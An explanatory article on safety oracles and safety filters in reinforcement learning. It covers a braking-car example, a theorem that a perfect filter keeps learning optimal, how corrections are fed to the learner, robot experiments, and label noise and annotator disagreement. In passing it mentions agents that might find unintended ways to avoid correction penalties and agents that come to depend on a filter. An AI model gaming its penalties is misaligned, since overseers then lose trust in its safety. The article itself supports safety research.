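# Safety oracles in learning safe policies, and how they are approximated

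## What a safety oracle is

A safety oracle is anything that labels an agent's proposed action in a given situation as safe or unsafe before the agent carries it out. Some oracles also supply a safe alternative. The oracle can be a human supervisor, a program that uses a physical model of the machine, or a trained neural network. Safety oracles are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, and they matter when some errors would be too harmful to make even once.

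### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step the world is in some *state* s. The agent picks an *action* a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the *reward* r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

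The agent normally starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards and learns them by acting. As *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out, an agent with no model of its world and no prior knowledge will therefore avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A huge penalty does not prevent the first catastrophe, because the agent receives the penalty only when the catastrophe happens. Saunders and colleagues defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophic, and an agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand of them in each game. That was to be expected in Pong, where the ordinary rules gave the agent no reason to avoid the forbidden zone. The rules of the other two games did give it a reason to avoid the catastrophes, but the agents never became good enough at the games to learn this.

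A policy can be trained in a simulator, where crashes cause no real harm, and then used in the real world, but this works only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues think accurate simulation of people is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

### A car 20 metres from a wall

For example, an agent controls a car driving straight at a wall 20 m away, with brakes that can slow it by 4 m/s every second. The state is the car's distance from the wall and its speed. Once a second, the agent chooses to brake fully, coast without friction, or accelerate. It earns reward for parking near the wall quickly, so it has some reason to brake late.

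The car needs v²/(2 × 4) metres to stop from speed v. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m to spare. At 13 m/s it needs 21.1 m, so it can no longer avoid a crash, although it has not hit anything yet. Even if the agent brakes at once and keeps braking, the car reaches the wall after 2.5 seconds, still moving at 3 m/s.

The *failure set* contains the states that are themselves harmful, here those where the gap is zero. The *safe set* contains every state from which some way of acting avoids the failure set forever. For this car, these are the states where the stopping distance is shorter than the gap. Doomed states belong to neither set.

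A *safe action* is one whose every possible next state lies in the safe set. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, which is in the safe set, and it coasts for one second. It is now 10 m from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, and needs 12.5 m to stop. Coasting was therefore unsafe, even though nothing visibly went wrong when the agent did it. If the agent had braked for that second, the car would be 12 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s, and would need only 4.5 m to stop.

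| Gap | Speed | Needed to stop | In the failure set? | In the safe set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | no | yes |
| 12 m (after braking for 1 s) | 6 m/s | 4.5 m | no | yes |
| 10 m (after coasting for 1 s) | 10 m/s | 12.5 m | no | no |
| 20 m | 13 m/s | 21.1 m | no | no |
| 0 m (2.5 s later, brakes on) | 3 m/s | 1.1 m | yes | no |

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe only if every possible next state is safe, and requires the probability of ever entering the failure set to be exactly zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) requires only that some policy avoid failure for a fixed number of steps with high probability, because the random disturbances in its setting are unbounded and safety cannot be guaranteed forever.

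Terminology also varies between papers. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set "safe", even when failure can no longer be avoided, and reserve "viable" for states from which the agent can still avoid failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in their review *The Safety Filter*, count a drone as unsafe once it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which matches the definitions above.

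### Three kinds of oracle

People use the word "oracle" for sources that supply quite different amounts of information.

A *failure detector* recognises a failure once it has happened. For the car, a switch in the bumper would be enough. Engineers can often define failure easily. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the examples of a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient's blood glucose spiking. In one of Eisele and colleagues' test tasks, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and four inequalities are enough to detect failure. They check whether the cart has left either end of its track and whether the pole has tilted too far to either side.

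An *action labeller* judges an action that the agent has not yet taken. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) study a nearly pure example in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. Their oracle takes a state and an action and returns either safe or unsafe. Their running example is a robot learning to vacuum a house without rolling down the stairs or over electrical cords. Between cleaning runs, the owner labels actions in situations that the robot has already met. During a run, the robot takes only actions already known to be safe. A label does not specify what to do instead of an unsafe action, so Bennett and colleagues also assume a *fallback policy*, which keeps the agent safe when it cannot take its own action. The vacuum cleaner can simply stay still, but the car's fallback policy is to brake, because doing nothing at 10 m/s is the unsafe action.

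A *correcting oracle* supplies the replacement as well. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues a person watches every action the agent proposes and, when one is catastrophic, sends a safe action to the environment in its place. The replacement is the *correction*. Software that does the same job between agent and environment goes by the name of *safety filter*, or *shield* in some papers. Oh and colleagues write the filter as a function φ(s, a) that returns the action to execute. They call it perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

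- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever a was;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a was safe already.

A *perfect oracle* blocks every unsafe action, blocks no safe action and always has a safe correction. An agent that starts in the safe set and acts only through such an oracle never fails. The starting state matters because in some states, such as 20 m and 13 m/s for the car, every action is unsafe, so no oracle can provide a safe correction.

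### Why labelling an action is harder than recognising a failure

A failure detector needs a description of harm. An action labeller also needs the dynamics, meaning how actions change states. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that in deterministic worlds, the practitioner specifies the failure set in advance, and that set and the dynamics together determine exactly which of the remaining states are safe and which lead inevitably to failure. Classifying those states therefore requires no further judgement about what counts as harm.

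On a wet road, the same car can brake at only 2 m/s². The wall and the failure set are unchanged, but stopping from 10 m/s now takes 25 m, so the state that was safe on the dry road is doomed. The bumper switch works equally well on both roads, but a labeller built for the dry road would approve speeds from which the car cannot stop in time on the wet one. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues assume only that the engineer can list the failures, not the doomed states.

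Checking one step ahead with a failure detector does not solve the problem either. If the car is 20 m away at 10 m/s and coasts for a second, the detector does not flag the state it reaches, but the car will crash within another second and a half whatever the agent does. The check has to look as far ahead as the longest delay between a mistake and its damage. Thomas and colleagues note that for a car this delay is naturally limited to the time it takes to stop completely. In other systems the point of no return is less obvious. Eisele and colleagues test a simulated two-legged walker that must not rise above a set height. Once the walker is in the air, no action can undo too strong a push-off.

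The delay between an error and the resulting failure can be much longer in games. Saunders and colleagues observe that just before a player loses a point at Pong, it is often too late to save it, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. They therefore limited their experiments to catastrophes that a last-moment change of course can avert, so that the human overseer only had to see one coming and needed no skill at the game. This is a sizeable concession, because it selects the cases in which labelling an action is not much harder than recognising a failure.

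### Where the idea came from

Several research communities arrived at this arrangement separately. It has the longest history in control theory. Hsu and colleagues credit Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, with pioneering the mathematics of pursuit and evasion behind many safety filters, in which the controller is the evader and the worst possible disturbance is the pursuer. In imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict when a learning driver was about to stray from a reference driver, and gave the reference driver control at those moments. The reference driver could be a human, but in their experiments it was a rule-based program in a racing simulator. Their main aim was to make fewer requests, or *queries*, to the expert.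 Saunders and colleagues followed in 2017 with the human who blocks actions outright. Shields came from formal methods, the mathematical verification of software and hardware, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces them to the runtime monitoring of programs and the formal supervision of control software. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the shield to learning agents, computing it in advance from a logical specification and a coarse model of the environment. Pflueger and Everett (2025) use the phrase "safety oracle" in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, where they observe that a group of existing learning methods assume access to one during training and propose a way to do without it.

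### Two ways to be wrong

Hsu and colleagues concede that computing a perfect filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest, so the oracles people build are approximations. An approximate oracle can err in two ways. A *missed unsafe action* is an unsafe action that it allows, such as coasting at 10 m/s with 20 m left. A *needless block* is a safe action that it refuses, such as coasting at 5 m/s with 20 m left, after which the car would have 15 m left and need about 3 m to stop.

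The statistical names for these errors can be confusing because they depend on which answer counts as positive. Saunders and colleagues, like Pflueger and Everett, call a missed unsafe action a false negative, but it is a false positive if "safe" is the positive answer.

Designers usually accept more needless blocks in exchange for fewer missed unsafe actions, because a missed unsafe action can end in a crash, while a needless block reduces the agent's performance. Pflueger and Everett require that their approximation never label an unsafe state safe, but they tolerate it labeling safe states unsafe. Too much caution makes a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues describe early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

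## What a learner gains from a perfect oracle

A perfect oracle keeps an agent from failing while it learns, but its effect on how well the agent eventually does its task is less obvious. Whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action, a different action replaces it, so the agent never finds out what the unsafe one leads to. Oh and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which this interference seemed to limit performance, but they prove that interference from a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run.

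### Making the filter part of the environment

Oh and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those that are certain never to enter the failure set.

They define the safe set, which they write Ω*, using *controlled-invariant* sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the agent in it forever, however the random part of the dynamics turns out. Ω* is the largest such set that contains no failure state. In a state s of Ω*, the safe actions are

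A_safe(s) = { a : every state s′ that can follow s under a lies in Ω* }.

Oh and colleagues prove that the agent must take only these actions, because a fixed policy with any chance of taking another one has some chance of failing later. If such a policy could leave Ω* and still be certain to avoid failure, the states from which it had that certainty would also form a controlled-invariant set. Adding them to Ω* would give a larger controlled-invariant set, but Ω* is already the largest.

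In this notation, a perfect filter meets two conditions: φ(s, a) ∈ A_safe(s) for every action a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a ∈ A_safe(s). Oh and colleagues also call such a filter *least-restrictive* because of the second condition. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. If the car has to slow down, full braking and gentler braking may both be safe.

The *filtered decision process* is what the agent faces when the filter counts as part of the environment. Its states are those of Ω*, and its actions and discount factor are the original ones. Its dynamics and rewards are

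P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

No action is unsafe in this process. When the car is 20 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, choosing "coast" makes it brake. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and the agent needs no information about the filter.

### The theorem

Apart from technical conditions that make the expectations well defined, Oh and colleagues assume that every training episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the filter, dynamics and rewards do not change over time. The filter's existence is the demanding assumption, since it requires exact knowledge of which states are doomed. Starting in Ω* also takes some care, because a doomed state can look harmless. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) train controllers for a small drone and draw random starting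 states until they find one from which their filter can certify an action.

Under these assumptions, the theorem has three parts:

- *Safe learning.* Whatever policies the algorithm produces during training, the agent never leaves Ω*.
- *Convergence.* If an algorithm converges on discounted decision processes with unchanging dynamics and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered process.
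- *Optimality.* Take any policy whose value in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible there. If the agent runs it through the same filter in the original environment, it never fails, and its value is within ε of what the best safe policy achieves.

Learning is safe by induction, because the agent starts in Ω* and every action it executes keeps it there. This holds even if the agent acts at random or has a badly designed reward function that rewards hitting the wall.

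Convergence holds because the filtered process is a discounted decision process with unchanging dynamics and bounded rewards. Any existing convergence proof therefore applies with P_φ and r_φ in place of P and r. Oh and colleagues note that the algorithm's other requirements must still hold, such as suitable step sizes and enough visits to the states and actions.

The proof of optimality compares two equations. The best achievable value V(s) of a state satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

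V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ],

which equates the value of a state with the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of where it leads. In the original problem, the agent has to stay safe, so the maximum runs over A_safe(s). In the filtered process it runs over all actions, but each action a takes effect as φ(s, a). A perfect filter's output is always in A_safe(s), and every action in A_safe(s) is the output for at least one proposal, namely itself. Both maxima therefore run over the same set, and the two equations are identical. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree. A near-optimal policy also earns the same in both processes, because the same actions reach the machine.

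### An example with three actions

An agent has a single state and three actions, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Two actions are safe: "careful" gives a reward of 1 per step, and "fast" gives 2. The third, "reckless", gives 30 once and ends in failure. A reward of c at every step has a discounted return of c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c, so being careful forever returns 10 and going fast forever returns 20. Judged by reward alone, the best plan is to be reckless immediately, which returns 30. Going fast for n steps first would return 20 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

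| Filter | Error | Best plan for the learner | Value | Ends in failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | reckless at once | 30 | yes |
| Perfect | none | fast forever | 20 | no |
| Also blocks "fast" | needless block | careful forever | 10 | no |
| Lets "reckless" through | missed unsafe action | reckless at once | 30 | yes |

Suppose the perfect filter replaces "reckless" with "careful". An agent that proposes "reckless" once and "fast" from then on gets 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. It would get 20 by always proposing "fast", so it learns to do that from the start.

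More training doesn't fix either error. If the filter also blocks "fast", the learner can never earn a reward above 10. If the filter misses "reckless", a better learning algorithm will choose "reckless" more reliably, because it has the highest reward. A missed unsafe action with a lower reward than the safe ones would do less damage, because training wouldn't lead the agent to repeat it.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), the actions a filter can verify are a subset of the safe ones, so the filter never passes an unsafe action but may refuse a safe one. The optimality argument still works with this smaller set in place of A_safe(s). The learner then approaches the best policy the filter allows, which in the example is worth 10 instead of 20.

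### What the agent does instead

Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and sorted them by how they change the agent's action.

*Replacement* substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. The substitute can come from a fallback policy or a random draw among the safe actions. Some replacement methods stay closer to the agent's choice by *resampling*. In one, the filter draws several new actions near the blocked one and executes the closest safe one, or uses the fallback policy if none is safe. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can take a ranked list of actions from the agent and execute the highest-ranked safe one.

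*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If a policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "careful", "fast" and "reckless", masking sets the 0.2 to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. This requires knowing the whole set of safe actions, not just whether one action is safe. That is manageable for a short list of actions but difficult for continuous ones such as steering angles. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for the continuous case, and their own method works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range.

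*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and can brake at any rate up to 4 m/s². Braking at any rate above about 0.87 m/s² is safe for the next second, so if the agent proposes coasting, projection brakes at roughly 0.9 m/s² instead. A second later the car is 10.45 m from the wall at 9.1 m/s and needs 10.35 m to stop, so it must brake almost fully to stay safe. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the search for the closest safe action fail.

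One study compared three ways of filtering unsafe actions, which were replacement by random safe actions, projection and masking. It tested them on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and ran each of five learning algorithms with ten random seeds. None of the filtered agents broke the safety limits, while the unfiltered ones still did so occasionally after their training had converged. On the drone task, agents trained with replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the filter least often. Both tasks involve holding a machine near a balance point, so safety and good performance largely coincide, and the ranking may not carry over to tasks where they conflict.

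### What the learner should see

After a correction, the environment executes a different action from the one the agent proposed. A learning algorithm trains on records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so the designer has to decide which action to record.

The learner should use the reward for the action that the environment executed, r(s, φ(s, a)), and the state that followed, as the filtered decision process prescribes. If the agent were credited with the 30 that "reckless" would have earned, it would learn to keep proposing "reckless".

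Which action to record depends on the algorithm. Recording the proposed action fits the filtered process and suits *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices. Recording the executed action describes the unfiltered environment correctly and suits *off-policy* algorithms, which can also learn from another policy's choices. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. They suggest this is because replacement moves the action further from anything the policy would have chosen.

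Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward each time the filter corrects an action. In the three-action example, suppose the filter replaces "reckless" with "fast". Always proposing "reckless" is then worth 20, the same as always proposing "fast", so the learner has no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of 1 per correction, always proposing "reckless" is worth 10, so the learner learns to propose "fast".

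Penalizing corrections does not lower the best achievable value under a perfect filter, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument but add that in practice nothing guarantees that the final policy will propose only safe actions. In their drone experiments, the best penalty was proportional to the squared size of the correction, so the agent could learn how far its proposal was from being acceptable. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that an agent may find an unintended way to avoid the penalty.

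### Do filters slow learning?

A common complaint about filters is *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a controller that keeps trying to violate a constraint while the filter keeps stopping it, so the machine oscillates and wastes effort. When they trained a drone controller without a filter and then added one, the drone followed its path poorly. A controller trained with the filter and a penalty flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

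This fits the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns agents that train with the filter in place. Such an agent experiences the results of the filter's corrections, so if the oscillation reduces reward, the optimal policy avoids it. But if the oscillation only wears out the motors and the reward doesn't penalize wear, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to stop.

A subtler problem is that many blocked actions can lead to the same correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). For the car, accelerating, coasting and braking at 0.5 m/s² all become braking at about 0.9 m/s², with the same reward and next state.

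Many algorithms for continuous actions train a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-run value of an action, and then shift the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If the critic is accurate, its estimate is the same for all these blocked actions. An agent that proposes coasting therefore gets no signal to brake harder, even if braking at 2 m/s² would be best. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate this for one state of a simulated drone. After 50 updates, the policy still proposed unsafe actions, and the corrected action was not the best safe action either. An inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may leave a slope for the policy to follow.

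Markgraf and colleagues also study an alternative in which the projection is the last layer of the policy network, which lets the algorithm compute how a small change in the proposal changes the executed action. They prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. But moving an unsafe proposal slightly, directly towards or away from the edge of the safe actions, does not change the executed action, so the signal in that direction is now zero however inaccurate the critic is.

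In tests on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better than putting the projection inside the policy. Some runs with the projection inside the policy failed to converge. Extra penalty terms fixed these failures, and this version then did at least as well as a penalised filter in the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With A2C, which chooses actions at random from a learned distribution and whose critic judges only states, the two arrangements give identical updates.

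Penalties also restore the missing slope when the filter is part of the environment, because a proposal further from the safe actions now receives a larger penalty. They clearly improved A2C on the two balancing tasks. On the pendulum, however, too large a penalty could greatly reduce performance, and penalties slightly worsened A2C on a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. A likely reason is that an agent that adds randomness to its actions sometimes overshoots the edge of the safe actions, and the penalty then pushes it away from the edge even if the best route runs along it.

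None of this contradicts the theorem, but it shows how little the theorem guarantees about a particular training run. The convergence part only preserves a guarantee the algorithm already had, and Markgraf and colleagues observe that learners rarely find optimal policies in continuous state and action spaces. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the remaining error shrinks to zero but not how many steps that takes. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

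Filtering can also speed up learning, because the agent spends no time exploring states from which it can only fail. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, filtered agents received more reward than unfiltered ones at the start of training and converged about as fast or faster.

The optimality guarantee also holds only if the same filter stays on after training. In the version of the example where the filter replaces "reckless" with "fast", an agent that always proposes "reckless" is optimal with the filter but fails on its first step without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that agents can come to depend on a filter in this way, and that penalties reduce this dependence.

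### Budgets for failure

Reinforcement learning researchers more often express safety as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which failure has a cost and the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a set limit.

The budget limits an average, so an individual run can still fail. Suppose failure has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01. In the three-action example, one optimal policy is to be reckless on the first step with probability 0.01 and otherwise go fast forever. This policy fails in one run in a hundred, and its value is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.1, which is 0.1 more than the value of always going fast.

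If the formulation discounts costs in the same way as rewards, the budget permits even an agent that is reckless with a probability of about 0.001 at every step. This agent also has an expected discounted cost of 0.01 and a value of 20.1, but it is certain to fail eventually, after about 1,000 steps on average.

Oh and colleagues mention variants that cap the expected cost at each step or limit the average over the worst outcomes, and these generally allow individual failures too. Their own formulation is the limiting case with a budget of zero. The looser formulation has the practical advantage of needing no oracle. Krasowski and colleagues point out that methods with soft constraints can learn about safety from experience, without an explicit model of the agent or its environment. They see much potential in such methods where unsafe actions do no major damage. However, the experience includes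 failures, especially early in training.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a robot with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a fixed spot inside a square wall without touching any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the surrounding wall.

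The agent receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to compute the safe set exactly, so Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. They built two filters from these. The *value-based* filter relies on the network's estimate. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the robot comes safely to a stop.

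The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, in which a failure ended the episode, so the agent lost its future reward. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm for constrained decision processes. Each method had five random seeds and a limit of 100,000 steps in Goal or 150,000 in Circle.

| Method | Failures while learning the task | Final reward in Goal | Final reward in Circle |
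| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with rollout-based filter | none | about level with the other SAC agents | highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | some, but fewer than either baseline | about level with the other SAC agents | clearly below the rollout-based filter |
| SAC without a filter | second most in Goal, most in Circle | about level with the filtered agents | clearly below the rollout-based filter |
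| CPO | most in Goal, second most in Circle | much lower; level with the others after longer training | very little; comparable to the value-based filter after longer training |

The rollout-based filter also made learning much faster in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an unfiltered agent into the wall, while the filtered agent uses its steps for useful driving. In Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter had less to prevent.

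The absence of failures supports the safe-learning part of the theorem. The rewards support optimality less directly, because neither filter is perfect. If its simulation is accurate, the rollout-based filter blocks every unsafe action, but it also blocks safe actions after which the fallback policy could not stop the robot in time. Its good results suggest that blocking these safe actions reduces reward only slightly in these two tasks.

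The comparison may somewhat overstate how well the value-based filter performs, because Oh and colleagues chose its threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest reward and fewest failures. They state that every method had the same model capacity, but their implementation details list hidden layers of 64 units for CPO and 256 for SAC, which makes CPO's poor results harder to interpret. The published version of the paper links to their code, so others can rerun the comparison with networks of equal size.

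The failure counts also exclude failures during the filter's own training. The fallback policy took 2 million steps to train, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times the budget for Circle. Once trained, the filter can be reused without retraining on any number of tasks with the same dynamics and failure set. Failures during those 2 million steps were harmless because they happened in a simulator. A robot that learned its fallback policy in the real world by the same method would have no filter to protect it during training.

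## What must be true for the labels and corrections to be right

The optimality theorem assumes a perfect filter. Whether a real person or program can act as one depends partly on the situation. A label can be wrong because people disagree about what counts as harm, or because the oracle doesn't look far enough ahead or can't see something that matters. A correction can fail even when the label was right, because no safe action is left or the correction comes too late.

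### People agree on what counts as failure

Two people overseeing the same robot may label an action differently. If a robot vacuum cleaner finds a crumpled receipt on the floor, one person in the house may want to keep it while the other considers it rubbish, so they would give "vacuum here" different labels. Saunders and colleagues avoid defining harm in advance by counting an action as catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. That works for one overseer but doesn't settle a disagreement between two.

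If two people with different standards of safety label the robot's actions, the same situation can get conflicting labels, and no rule fits them all. If one person's labels always override the other's, the robot learns that person's rule, and more training won't make it safer by the other's standards.

Recent evidence on how often people disagree comes mostly from research on language models, where people label text or records of what a software agent did. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged 160 such records and disagreed on whether 32 of them (20%) were safe. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators disagreed on 6 of 216 records (about 3%). They had a written safety criterion for each case, which probably reduced disagreement, but the two studies also used different cases.

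People agree least about borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators agreed only moderately on prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong (kappa = 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed most on clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts. This matters for a safety oracle because an agent that gets more reward by braking late will spend much of its time near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

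*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or people may have different values. The paper reports signs of all three in a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't clearly cover. Training labellers better can fix misunderstandings and clearer instructions can fix ambiguity, but neither resolves a difference in values. A majority vote hides that difference, so a model trained on the result gets no information that some groups considered an output harmful.

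### The oracle looks far enough ahead

Some catastrophes, like many lost points in Pong, become inevitable long before they happen. Saunders and colleagues call the others *locally avoidable*.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where the right passage has an ordinary floor and the left has a conveyor belt that moves faster than the robot can drive and drops it down a stairwell ten steps later. Nothing bad happens at the fork, so an overseer who only watches for stairs approves "left". By the time the stairs come into view, every action is unsafe and the overseer has no correction to offer. The learner can then discover that going left is unsafe only by falling, as it would have without an oracle.

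Learned oracles can have the same problem. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic that multiplies its estimate of failure by a discount factor for every step until the failure, so actions that lead to distant failures get low scores. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to failure in 22 steps scores 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, and a filter that blocks actions scoring above 0.1 would allow it.

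### The oracle sees everything that matters

Suppose a robot holds an opaque bottle over a plate. Tilting the bottle is safe if it is empty and causes a spill if it is full, but the camera image is the same either way. Any rule based only on the image must give both cases the same label, so it either misses spills or blocks harmless tilts. A human who sees only the image has the same problem. If the human knows what is in the bottle but the robot has only the image, the labels are correct, but the robot gets contradictory labels for identical images.

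Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm. Their filters used a *world model*, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into an internal state and predicts how actions will change it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had described world models as having the advantage of turning a partially observed problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. The robot experiments show that they do this only if the sensor readings contain the information needed for safety.

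In the bottle experiment, the arm tipped a bottle full of rice 50 times. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

Kim and colleagues then lowered the risk at which each filter intervened, aiming to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted risk above 2%, while the filter with touch could use a limit of 24%. In new trials with full bottles, both missed 14% of spills. With empty bottles, the camera-only filter needlessly blocked 82% of pours, about twice as many as the filter with touch (40%).

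Missing information can also make the correction wrong. In another task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A filter with only a colour camera lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it in all 20. On average, the colour-camera filter intervened before the wax reached the limit, but its correction usually left the pan on the hotplate.

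Kim and colleagues also trained a filter to predict infrared images from colour images, so that it needed only the colour camera during use. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the infrared filter and at less consistent temperatures. It learned from the extra training data that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't measure the temperature.

### Labels are free of noise and don't change

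Suppose distraction makes an overseer miss 1% of unsafe proposals, at random. If an agent proposes the same unsafe action 100 times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Noise also harms a learner that tries to work out the rule behind the labels. Bennett and colleagues assume noiseless labels, and their algorithm discards any candidate rule that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label would make it permanently discard the true rule.

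Asking several people reduces random errors. If three people each make independent mistakes 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that people share. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), which develops a questionnaire about how dangerous robots seem, notes that perceived and actual danger can differ. Its example is new drivers who learn to control a skid and then crash more often, possibly because they feel safer and take more risks.

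Labels can also go out of date. "Drive down the hallway" was safe for the vacuum cleaner yesterday, but today there is a vase in the way. If the robot's state includes the vase, this is a new state that needs its own label. If it doesn't, the old label is now wrong because the robot can't see everything that matters.

People can also change their minds about what counts as harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that written definitions of harmful content change often, and that retraining every group of annotators after each change would cost too much. Labels made under old and new definitions can then end up in the same dataset. *AnySafe* (2025) partly solves this problem for robots with a filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid as input, so the user can change the failure set without retraining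 the filter.

If the filter changes during training, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, because the learner's environment is changing too.

### Why a yes-or-no label tells the learner less

Bennett and colleagues use binary labels because people find it more natural to say whether an action is safe than to rate its safety with a number. But a binary label gives the learner less information about states it hasn't seen.

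For example, a robot on a table moves forward 10 cm at a time, so moving is unsafe within 10 cm of the edge. The robot doesn't know this distance. The oracle labels moving "safe" at 50 cm from the edge and "unsafe" at 5 cm. If moving is never more dangerous further from the edge, the robot can conclude only that the boundary between safe and unsafe lies somewhere between 5 and 50 cm. Moving at 30 cm is safe, but a robot that takes only actions it knows to be safe won't move there.

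Now suppose the oracle gives a number that is positive for safe actions and is known to rise linearly with distance. If it returns 40 at 50 cm and −5 at 5 cm, the line through these two points crosses zero at 10 cm, which is the boundary. Bennett and colleagues illustrate a similar case in which the numbers are noisy, and the uncertain region is still far smaller than with noiseless binary labels. However, this depends on knowing the shape of the function. If the true score isn't linear, the robot may put the boundary in the wrong place.

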